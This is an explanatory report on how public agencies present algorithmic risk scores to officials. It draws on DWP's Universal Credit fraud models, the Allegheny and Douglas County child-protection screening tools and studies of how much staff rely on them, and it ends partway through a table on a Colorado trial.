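# Interface design for algorithmic decision support in public-sector management

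## What is a decision support screen, and who in a public agency reads it?

A decision support tool is software that gives an official a prediction, ranking, recommendation or summary and leaves the decision to them. Public agencies use these tools to pick benefit claims to check, help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and show staff the most urgent messages first. The decision support screen is the part the official sees, such as a number beside a name, a red mark on a list, or a paragraph at the top of a case file.

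Interface design covers the choices about what that screen shows and how. If a model estimates an 83% chance that a claim is fraudulent, the official may see "83%", "high risk", "refer for review", or only a new case in the queue. Each display gives the official different information for the decision, even though the model is the same.

### One request, from old records to a new decision

One well-documented case is Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the software that checks these requests for fraud, reports that the department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report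 by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the steps a request goes through.

A machine learning program, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, builds a model from past claims whose outcome DWP already knows. The model gives each new request for an advance a risk score, here the probability that the request contains fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold set by DWP, payment stops and the request goes to a caseworker, an official who applies the rules to individual cases. The caseworker looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the advance. DWP then adds the outcome to the model's data, so caseworkers' decisions affect later scores.

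The display step is unusual because the caseworker sees no score and does not learn that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a randomly chosen control group, so a case's arrival in the queue does not prove that it scored high. DWP says the arrangement is meant to reduce human bias, but it also makes the model's performance easier to measure accurately. DWP compares caseworkers' decisions on the model's referrals with their decisions on the control group, and by that measure the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. If caseworkers could see the scores, some might decline a request because of its score, which would make the model look better than it is.

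Claimants can appeal a refused advance in the ordinary way, but if hiding the score leaves a caseworker unaware that a model picked the case, the caseworker cannot tell the claimant. DWP also withholds much of the technical detail from the public. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, has pressed for more openness about the department's fraud algorithms. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes him as saying that without public trust, "government is doomed to fail in this area".

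Faults in the data carry through every step of this path. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a second model for finding messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm. It was trained on messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent, but those staff had marked only messages containing particular key words. The department notes in *Urgent Journal Messages* that some urgent messages may therefore be labelled non-urgent in the data. Redesigning the screen cannot recover the urgency of those messages, because the data does not record it.

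The last step is recording the decision. Some records contain only the outcome, while fuller ones also include what the official saw, the reasons given, and any override, meaning a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Without these extra details, an agency cannot find out later whether the screen helped.

### Threshold and base rate

The model does not determine where the threshold should go. If DWP lowers it, the department catches more fraud but delays more honest claimants and needs more caseworkers; raising it has the opposite effects. DWP estimates that the advances model saved £4.4 million over three years, though it cannot separate out what the model cost to build and run. When staff approve a referred request, it takes a median of one day longer than an automatic approval, and the claimant has to find extra evidence. This burden falls unevenly: DWP's own analysis,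 summarised by the National Audit Office, found a mismatch between referral and confirmed fraud for non-UK nationals and for claimants aged 45 and over. Although a human decides every referred case, the claimants still have to go through the check.

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is among all the cases the tool sees. Without it, "three times as effective as random selection" tells a caseworker little. Suppose 2 in 100 requests are fraudulent. The tool's queue then contains 6 fraudulent requests in every 100, and the caseworker should expect to approve nearly everything in it. If the base rate is 20 in 100, the same phrase describes a queue with 60 fraudulent requests in every 100.

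Published figures for the urgent-message model put its 2024 precision at 15.3%, so about 85 of every 100 messages it marked were not urgent. Its recall was 79.7%, so it missed about one urgent message in five. DWP says it expects low precision because urgent messages are so rare. That precision may be tolerable in a tool that only changes the order in which staff read messages, since they reply to the unmarked ones too, but it would be much harder to defend in a tool that stopped payments.

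### What can appear on the screen

The outputs of decision support tools take a few forms. The dashboard in the table below is DWP's own, and the other examples are illustrative.

| Output | What the official gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number for how likely the model thinks an outcome is | A hotline worker sees "17" on a scale of 1 to 20 beside a report of neglect |
| Risk band | A named or coloured category that covers a range of scores | A probation officer sees "medium" beside a name |
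| Recommendation | An action | A court officer sees "release" |
| Alert | A message that arrives unasked when a case crosses a threshold | A ward manager's phone buzzes because a patient's readings have worsened |
| Explanation | The factors behind an output | A housing officer sees "three missed rent payments" under a score |
| Ranked worklist | Cases in the order the tool suggests | A food inspectors' supervisor opens a list with the riskiest kitchens at the top |
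| Dashboard | Many cases, people or teams on one page | A Universal Credit case manager sees a caseload with urgent messages in red |
| Written summary | A passage of prose | A social worker reads half a page on a family's earlier contacts with the agency |

The "17" in the first row is easy to misread as a 17% risk. A 1-to-20 score comes from sorting cases by predicted risk into twenty groups, with 20 the highest. It shows how a family's predicted risk ranks against that of other cases, not the probability of an outcome.

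Real screens combine these forms. The urgent-message tool searches each message for certain words and phrases, weights them, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. The case manager doesn't see any of these steps. If the probability is over the threshold, a red flag (a mark that singles out one item on a list) appears on the dashboard, and the case manager can remove it or add one by hand. The tool handles around 2 million messages a month and replaced a manual process that took more than 24 hours to flag a message.

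The form of an output also reveals little about the technology behind it. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five types: hand-coded systems, whose rules people write; glass-box systems, which learn from data and whose logic people can follow; black-box systems, which also learn from data but whose logic people can't follow; general-purpose systems, such as large language models; and agentic systems, which carry out tasks themselves. They point out that a system that "suggests" might produce one number or several paragraphs. They also reviewed widely cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support. A finding about officials who read a score may therefore not hold for those given a summary.

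### A test on live benefit claims

One tool now on trial shows that a modest-sounding output can have serious consequences. Since 2022 DWP has run Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes. Claimants selected for review have two weeks to send evidence or risk having their payments suspended, and then have a telephone interview. At the time of the audit office's report, DWP selected cases using simple rules or at random. In 2024–25 the reviews found errors in 20% of claims, against an expected 24%. A random sample for DWP's annual statistics also found errors in 24%, which makes the targeting look worse than chance. DWP replied that the comparison is limited because the reviews look for larger errors, while the statistical sample counts anything from 10p upwards. The department's equality analysis put the gain from targeting at around 12 percentage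 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they leave it unclear how much the rules achieve.

In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP said staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. It may be the model that the audit office had described a year earlier as in development to help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims.

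A few weeks before that report, the minister Lilian Greenwood told a member of parliament that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because a case review checks whether a claim is accurate, and the reviewer passes the claim to the counter-fraud team only if they suspect fraud. A reviewer's judgement therefore comes between the model's selection of a claim and a fraud investigation. How independent that judgement is depends partly on what the reviewer sees about why the claim was selected.

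### Caseworkers and their managers

A caseworker reads the screen to decide what should happen to one person. A frontline manager, such as a hotline supervisor, benefit office team leader or ward manager, uses the same screen for different work. The manager supervises caseworkers, inspectors or similar staff, and makes, approves or allocates their decisions.

When managers approve a decision, they judge a case that somebody else has prepared. They may see both the tool's score and the caseworker's proposal, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence if the caseworker saw the score before writing the proposal. DWP's case reviews divide the work in a similar way. Contractor staff conduct many of the reviews but have no authority to decide entitlement, so a DWP official makes any such decision using a file that someone else assembled.

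A team leader allocating work has to read many cases at once. With six staff and forty flagged cases, it doesn't help the leader much to see all forty rated "high", because the leader needs to know which ones can wait until Thursday. A caseworker with a single file open needs to know what to do for the person in it, which the case's place in the queue doesn't show.

Managers also read the screen to learn about their staff. DWP tracks how many case reviews each agent completes per day (1.07 on average in 2024–25) and what share of them uncover an error. If managers break such figures down by named employee, the software that ranks claimants also ranks caseworkers. Managers can track overrides in the same way, and a caseworker who knows that the team leader sees every override may hesitate to make one.

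After a complaint or an appeal, the manager often has to account for a decision that someone else made months earlier, based on a screen that has since changed. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an active debate among scholars over who should answer in this situation: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the company that built it. Whoever should answer in principle, the manager is usually the nearest person to ask.

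### Why a human still decides

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official to decide a case on its merits. Staff reviewing a case can pause the review if the claimant is in hospital, or phone before asking for documents if they are worried about the claimant's welfare. Software could make some of these allowances, but only if someone had foreseen the circumstance and the data recorded it. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. A caseworker with the power to depart from the rule can take that leave into account.

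The law supports the same conclusion. In most democracies, administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected, who can then contest them. "The model gave you 0.83" is a poor reason because the claimant has no way to answer it. The decision must also be the responsibility of a person whom the agency can question and discipline.

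When caseworkers have discretion, two of them may treat the same facts differently, and the freedom that allows mercy can also allow prejudice. This is part of the case for buying a tool. But tools often move discretion to an earlier point rather than removing it. Rystrøm and colleagues draw on the political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who described a shift from officials who judge case by case to systems in which the software already contains the judgement. Whoever sets the threshold for Universal Credit advances exercises discretion over more than a million requests a year, without meeting any of the people who made them.

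Lawyers and engineers often call an automated decision "human-in-the-loop" when a person takes part in it. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, applies the term to any automated decision process with human input. That includes both a caseworker who spends an hour on the evidence and one who clicks "accept" on forty cases in a morning. DWP calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard" in its advances model, but it works only if the humans catch a fair number of the tool's mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice.

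### Two ways to go wrong with advice

Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured at least one of these with objective data. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Trust is different from reliance, since an official may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway, or like a tool mainly because it tends to agree with them. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not apply to experienced officials.

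In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends either "investigate" or "close" in 100 cases and is right in 80. An official follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Tool right (80 cases) | Tool wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Official follows the tool | 76 right decisions | 14 wrong decisions |
| Official rejects the tool | 4 wrong decisions | 6 right decisions |

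The official agrees with the tool in 76 + 14 = 90 cases, an agreement rate of 90%. The official rejects 4 of the tool's 80 correct recommendations, so under-reliance is 5%, and accepts 14 of its 20 wrong ones, so over-reliance is 70%. The final decisions are right in 76 + 6 = 82 cases, compared with 80 if the tool had decided alone. The official's review adds only two correct decisions because it fixes six of the tool's errors but overturns four of its correct recommendations.

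Two officials can both have a 90% agreement rate and make different numbers of right decisions, depending on which recommendations they reject. Out of 100 cases, an official who rejects ten wrong recommendations makes 90 right decisions, while one who rejects ten right recommendations makes 70, fewer than the 80 the agency would get by accepting every recommendation. A manager who sees only agreement rates on a dashboard could not tell the two officials apart.

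Raees and Papangelis object to agreement as a measure for the same reason, and they excluded studies that recorded nothing else. High agreement may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it, or from an official who checked every case and found the tool right. The agreement rate also doesn't show how the official would have done without the tool. If the official in the table would have got 85 cases right unaided, the tool has led to three fewer correct decisions.

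An agency can quickly calculate an agreement rate from its own logs. Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer in each case, and in public administration that answer may not be known for years, if ever.

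## Do officials follow what the screen tells them?

Public agencies seldom know the right answer in a case, so researchers have found two ways to study over-reliance without it. Some write imaginary cases in which the advice conflicts with other evidence, and record whether people follow the advice or the evidence. Others look for real cases in which a fault made the software display the wrong number, and compare what staff saw with what they should have seen.

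Both methods can test three hypotheses about what officials do with a score.

| Hypothesis | How officials treat the score | What they do when the displayed score is wrongly low |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | They accept it even when other evidence contradicts it | They close cases that needed attention |
| Disregard | They decide as they would have without it | They decide as they did before the tool arrived |
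| Selective use | They follow it in some cases and set it aside in others | They close some cases and rescue others, depending on what else they know or believe |

Officials can use a tool's advice selectively in good or bad ways. A caseworker who sets aside a low risk score after reading an alarming hospital record is using the tool well. A bad form of selective use is selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with one's stereotypes or prior views.

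*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on both deference to software and disregard of it. Much of the work on deference, or automation bias, comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control. It separates errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it. The work on disregard, or algorithm aversion, shows that people stop following software after they see it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. In those experiments, people mostly forecast something, such as a student's grades or a shop's sales. Risk scores in public agencies are usually forecasts as well, so research on aircraft pilots may be a poor guide to what a hotline supervisor will do.

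### Experiments with imaginary cases

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance, which contradicted the other evidence they had. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the three experiments, including the second, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

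The finding of "no automation bias" means only that people gave an algorithm no more weight than they gave an expert. The result would have been the same if participants had trusted both too readily.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made them more alert to this bias, or civil servants may be less prone to it in general. Because both the type of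 participant and the timing changed between the experiments, the results don't show which explanation is right.

Prior views can come from expertise rather than prejudice. A police officer's hunch about where a robber will run, for instance, comes from training and years on the street. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested what happens when software contradicts such a hunch. In May 2021 they sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area and could go to one of two places. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place would seem natural. After a cash machine robbery, for example,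 officers expect the robbers to flee by motorway in a fast car, so a place near the motorway fitted their judgement and the other did not.

Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted recommendations that matched professional judgement more than those that did not. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was about 5.3 for the matching recommendations and between 4.7 and 5.0 for the others. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Officers were also more likely to follow a recommendation when they trusted it more, and each extra point of trust was associated with about 25% higher odds of following it.

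Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the advice that confirms what they already thought. Their data support a milder claim, because officers rated even the advice that went against their views above the middle of the scale. Their analysis left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so the results compare two kinds of advice but do not show how many officers changed their minds because of either.

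Qualitative research suggests the same. Selten and colleagues cite interviews by Snow (2021) and other case studies as evidence that frontline officials place great trust in their professional intuition and are unlikely to believe software that contradicts it. Interviews are a good way to learn about reasons like these, but a weak guide to how often officials act on them.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

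Evidence from real decisions is scarcer, and much of it comes from one hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Teachers, doctors, relatives and others call it when they are worried about a child. A caseworker called a call screener then either screens the report in, which means the county will investigate, or screens it out. In August 2016 the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The description below covers the tool as it worked in the years researchers have studied, up to 2019.

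The screener took the call and could search a county database for everyone involved. The database combined records of earlier child protection cases, criminal justice, benefits and behavioural health. After the screener entered the details of the report, the tool returned a score. The screener then recommended screening out, screening in, or a visit to find out whether an investigation was needed. According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the process took 25 to 35 minutes on average and ended with a report to a supervisor.

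The score came from two models. For each child in the report, one estimated the probability that the county would later remove the child from home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would call the hotline about the child again. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest one. If a child scored 15 for a repeat call and 17 for removal, and no sibling scored higher, the screener saw "17". The screen did not show which child or which outcome the number referred to, or any reasons for it.

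Under a second rule, the tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for removal from home. Despite the name, the screener could still recommend closing the report, but closing it required a supervisor's approval. A high score for a repeat call did not trigger the label, so two reports could both display "19" and only one would need a supervisor's approval to close. The tool displayed no score in about 7.5% of cases because it had too little information.

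The law also limited the tool's influence. Pennsylvania requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, whatever the score, so screeners had discretion mainly over suspected neglect and similar concerns.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from the 19 months before the launch with decisions from the 17 months after it. Staff screened in about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the county has only enough people to investigate that many. But the share screened in rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correctly calculated score qualified for the mandatory label, and it fell among reports with low and moderate scores. The share of investigations that ended with the county offering the family services also rose, from 18% to 21%.

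Given that shift, staff cannot have ignored the tool completely. They did not always follow it either. They screened in only 66% of the reports that were marked as mandatory on screen, so supervisors had agreed to close about a third of them.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For the tool's first two and a half years, some of its database queries about a family's history wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases might appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but the errors tended to make them too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct history in the database. The county fixed the fault in February 2019.

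The fault created a test that no ethics committee would have approved as a deliberate experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the score staff saw and the score the tool should have displayed. If staff simply followed the screen, two reports with the same displayed score would be equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was correct.

Among reports displaying a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the cases with wrongly low scores and in 15% of the others. Staff also screened in about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, so a low score did not always lead them to screen a report out.

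Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff responded less to scores that were too high than to scores that were too low. Their study covered a longer period and controlled for the type of allegation, the ages of the people involved, the month and the supervisor. At a given displayed score, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if the score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. They suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. The type of evidence may also matter, since a screener who finds three earlier cases in the database has a definite reason to distrust a low score, whereas a thin file is a less obvious reason to distrust a high one.

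In this episode, staff used other information as well as the score, and this protected some children from the tool's fault. The screeners may not have noticed any errors, since a screener who read the family's history and the call notes and gave the score little weight would have made the same decisions.

Two years later, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reworked their analysis with regression models in their second paper titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They point out that the fault did not affect cases at random, so those with wrongly low scores may have been riskier in ways that even the correct score did not capture. The data fit this suspicion. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the tool had displayed too low a number. A wrongly low score would not itself prompt an investigation, so something else about these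 families must have worried the staff.

The reanalysis also contains the best hint that Allegheny staff deferred to the tool. The tool mistakenly attached the mandatory label to 41 cases. Staff screened these in more often than similar cases without the label, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few cases, the difference in screening was not significant by the standard Fogliato and colleagues had set. The 2020 paper had used the wrongly labelled cases as evidence that staff judged independently, because they screened in 57% of them, compared with 66% of all labelled cases. Both readings can be true, since staff may have doubted the wrong labels more than the right ones but still deferred to some of them, perhaps because closing the case meant persuading a supervisor.

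The effect of the label is otherwise hard to determine. Decisions changed most in cases that qualified for it, which suggests that it had a considerable effect. Yet staff screened in qualifying cases at about the same rate when the fault had removed the label from the screen. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these cases still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool's arrival may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, a scoring tool can change how officials judge cases even when the score it shows is wrong.

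The episode is awkward for supervisors because staff worked around bad scores for two and a half years without knowing there was a fault to report. If the screen had listed the inputs to each score, someone might have noticed a family with a long history but a count of zero. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the list might have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the records, and they would then have missed more children.

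### Did staff follow the score differently by race?

Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners in Allegheny believed high scores more readily for some families than for others, a possibility raised by the experiment with teachers. Staff screened in 68% of reports about Black children and 59% of other reports before the tool arrived, and 62% and 53% afterwards, so the gap did not change. Investigating only the reports with the highest displayed scores would have widened it, to 66% against 51%. Screeners kept the gap narrower than that by using information other than the score, and they responded to a rise in the score in much the same way whatever the child's race.

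The two research teams disagree about the remaining racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues found that Black children were more likely to be investigated at the same predicted risk. Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant link with race once they accounted for the fault, which more often made scores too low for Black children and too high for white children. The difference also disappeared when they controlled more fully for the allegations and the people involved. Neither result rules out bias in the records, because families with more contact with public agencies have more history for the tool to count.

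### Senior, junior and temporary screeners

Hotline screeners who started before the score was launched in August 2016 had learned to judge reports without it, unlike those who started later. Cheng and Chouldechova used this difference to study the role of experience. Their data cover 28,736 reports and 76 screeners: 11 senior staff who had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it, 16 junior staff who started after the launch, and 49 temporary workers.

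Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than senior screeners' did. With other features of the report held equal, each extra point on the score raised the chance of a report being screened in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, this adds up to around 15 points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners. Senior screeners screened in more reports at every score, but the gap shrank from about 10 percentage points at the bottom of the scale to about 4 at the top.

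Temporary workers' decisions tracked the score no more closely than those of senior staff, although most had little chance to develop their own judgement on this hotline. This does not fit the obvious explanation that people who learned the job with a score on the screen rely on it more. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary workers may have used the tool too rarely to start relying on it. Supervisors also said that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could account for part of the difference.

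Junior screeners gave the score somewhat more weight than senior screeners did, but this does not show that their judgement was worse. The researchers had no reliable record of which children had really come to harm, so they could not say which group made better decisions. They found no significant difference in how the two groups coped with wrong scores. They also found no conclusive evidence that supervisors treated labelled cases differently according to the screener's experience.

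The score's accuracy seems to have affected screeners' agreement with it more than their seniority did. In reports about Black and white children, each additional point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation while the score was faulty, and about 1.9 percentage points after the county fixed it. Screeners who mostly judged the family's history for themselves would agree more often with a score that counted that history correctly. The two periods may differ in other ways, but an agency that tracked only its agreement rate could have mistaken this rise for growing deference to the score.

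### What child protection teams said about the score

Allegheny's data show what staff decided but not how they discussed the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide together which reports to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports. Only some teams could see the score, as part of a randomised trial, so it could not have influenced all 207 decisions.

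The score ran from 1 to 20 and expressed the risk that the county would remove the child from home within two years. A chart next to it showed the percentage of children removed at each score. The teams opened the score only after they had reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a view. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

When the score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they noted this and moved on, and no one questioned the number. Scores near the middle annoyed them because the team had to decide whether to investigate, and these scores didn't favor either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores useless. They paid more attention to very high and very low scores.

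At the time, a child with any score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. One team that was torn over a difficult report saw a score of 8 and, because it was near the middle of the scale, took it to reflect their own uncertainty. The chart beside the score showed that removal was unlikely, but caseworkers discussed only the scores, not the percentages.

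When a score contradicted them, the teams usually explained it away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these explanations were well founded. The tool did not use the new report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a divorce had set off a crisis. Other explanations were mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not include them. After three hours of training, many were still unsure what went into the score.

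Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team was about to close an allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and reconsidered whether a child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker messaged the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes meant more scrutiny of the family, and no team dropped an investigation because of a low score.

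The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The lack of a link may result as much from what the tool measures as from how staff used it. In Allegheny, decisions matched the scores to some extent even before staff could see them, because the screeners' judgments and the scores were based on the same histories. In Douglas County, the teams may have been judging mainly the new allegation, which was not included in the score. A couple of hundred reports is also a small sample for detecting a modest link.

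The transcripts contain little sign that caseworkers resisted the tool, though it was new and they knew that researchers would study the recordings. They opened the score as the rules required and did not treat it as a threat to their standing. They had already made up their minds by then, and they could close a case with a high score without special permission, although one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score.

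### Why studies of deference and disregard can both be right

Findings from cockpits and hospitals are compatible with those from the two counties, because conditions such as the time available differ in ways that plausibly change how people use advice. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks. A screener with half an hour for each report can open the family's records, but an official who has to clear forty cases in a morning usually cannot, and may defer to the score because there is no alternative.

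Officials also need information to check the score against. In an imaginary case, participants know only what the researcher has written. The Allegheny screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the history that the tool had miscounted, and they probably needed this information to handle wrong scores as well as they did. A supervisor who approves a decision on a real case from a one-page summary is closer to the participants' position than to the screeners'.

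Stakes affect the direction of errors as well as their number. People who expect to answer for a decision are less prone to automation bias, according to the same review, and caseworkers expect to answer for a child's death. But the fear of missing a child in danger makes a high score harder to dismiss than a low one. This fits the pattern in Allegheny, where staff departed from wrongly low scores more readily than from wrongly high ones. In Douglas County, staff screened out some cases despite scores of 19, but the only two decisions the researchers saw change both came after a high score. Officials who mainly fear wrongly accusing someone might well find a low score harder to dismiss.

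Expertise may give officials grounds for rejecting bad advice, although Allegheny's senior screeners handled wrong scores no better than their junior colleagues. Expertise may also give officials the confidence to reject good advice. The Dutch police officers may have been right about the motorway, or they may just have been used to it. Some research in other fields has found that experienced and confident users are more prone to automation bias.

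Trust may also grow as a tool ages. Selten and colleagues observe that automation bias appears mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and all the evidence from the two counties comes from a tool's first few years. Staff turnover could also increase trust. Allegheny's 11 senior screeners handled 41% of the reports in Cheng and Chouldechova's data, and whoever replaces them will never have done the job without a score.

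## What happened when agencies showed a risk score for some cases and not for others?

The studies of Allegheny and Douglas counties describe how staff used a score, but not whether displaying it made children better off. To learn that, an agency has to display the score for some families, withhold it for similar families, and follow both groups. Researchers have attempted this comparison in three American counties, including Douglas, each time in child protection screening. The three counties use closely similar tools, which score the risk of removal from home from 1 to 20 without considering the new report.

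### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties that ran for 17 months from November 2020. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each household to the score group or the control group the first time someone reported it, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again.

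Three or four supervisor-led teams of about five people met each weekday morning. After someone read a new report aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. For families in the score group, the screen showed the highest score among the children in large type, with each child's score and a chart of removal rates nearby. It showed no scores for families in the control group. The note-taker wrote down the score or "No Score", and the team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require it. The notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

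The score gave the teams few new facts, since they could already look up nearly all the information behind it, yet it seems to have helped children. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the control group.

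The researchers also built a harm index that gives equal weight to six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, including visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046, so chance alone would produce a difference this large slightly less than 5% of the time). By comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial than for the rest. The effect of showing the score was clearest among the most severely harmed children. About 1.5% of the control group fell into the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of the score group.

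Teams achieved this without investigating more families. They screened in about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it.

### How a score can help without being followed

If teams investigated the same number of families and did not favour those with high scores, they must have improved their choices in some other way. Grimon and Mills looked at the children whose reports the teams had closed. Children in the score group later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those in the control group, although this result is significant only at the looser 10% level. The county investigated neither group after these reports, and randomisation had made the two sets of families similar at the start. The most likely explanation is that teams with a score were better at recognising which children they could safely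 leave alone.

The investigation results support the same conclusion. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in after seeing a score, compared with 6% of those screened in without one. The county did not give investigators the score, so they had no obvious reason to search harder in one group.

Grimon and Mills think the score changed what the teams paid attention to. A team that sees a score of 17 can take the family's long history as given and spend its time on what the model lacks, such as what the caller saw this week, who has custody now, and whether things are getting worse. The discussion notes give this idea some support. With a score available, teams were 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Only the second change was significant at the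 usual 5% level, and it is the less convincing evidence of the two. A team that has just looked at a summary of a family's history might write "prior" more often without thinking more carefully about the case.

Almost all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the team talked for at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. This pattern is better evidence that the score helped by summarizing the family's past, since a summary should help most when there is a lot to think about. Even so, Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have worked as a reminder to consider the family's history.

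Teams had good reasons not to follow the score. State law required them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child had no history and a low score. It also barred an investigation when the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect, however long the family's record. The score predicts what will happen to a child but not whether an investigation would change that, which the team also needs to know. The county had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

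An agency that tracked only how often staff agreed with the score would have concluded that this display had no effect. For the same reason, the lack of a link between scores and decisions in Douglas County's recorded meetings does not prove that the score was useless there. It may have had less chance to help, though, because teams opened it only after they had formed a view.

### Would the score have done better alone?

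Grimon and Mills could not legally let the tool decide for a third group of families, so they used data from the control group to simulate its decisions. The simulated rule investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. Grimon and Mills then estimated each child's outcome according to what the staff had done and what the rule would have done.

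| | Rule would investigate | Rule would close the case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the harm that hospitals recorded | Assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
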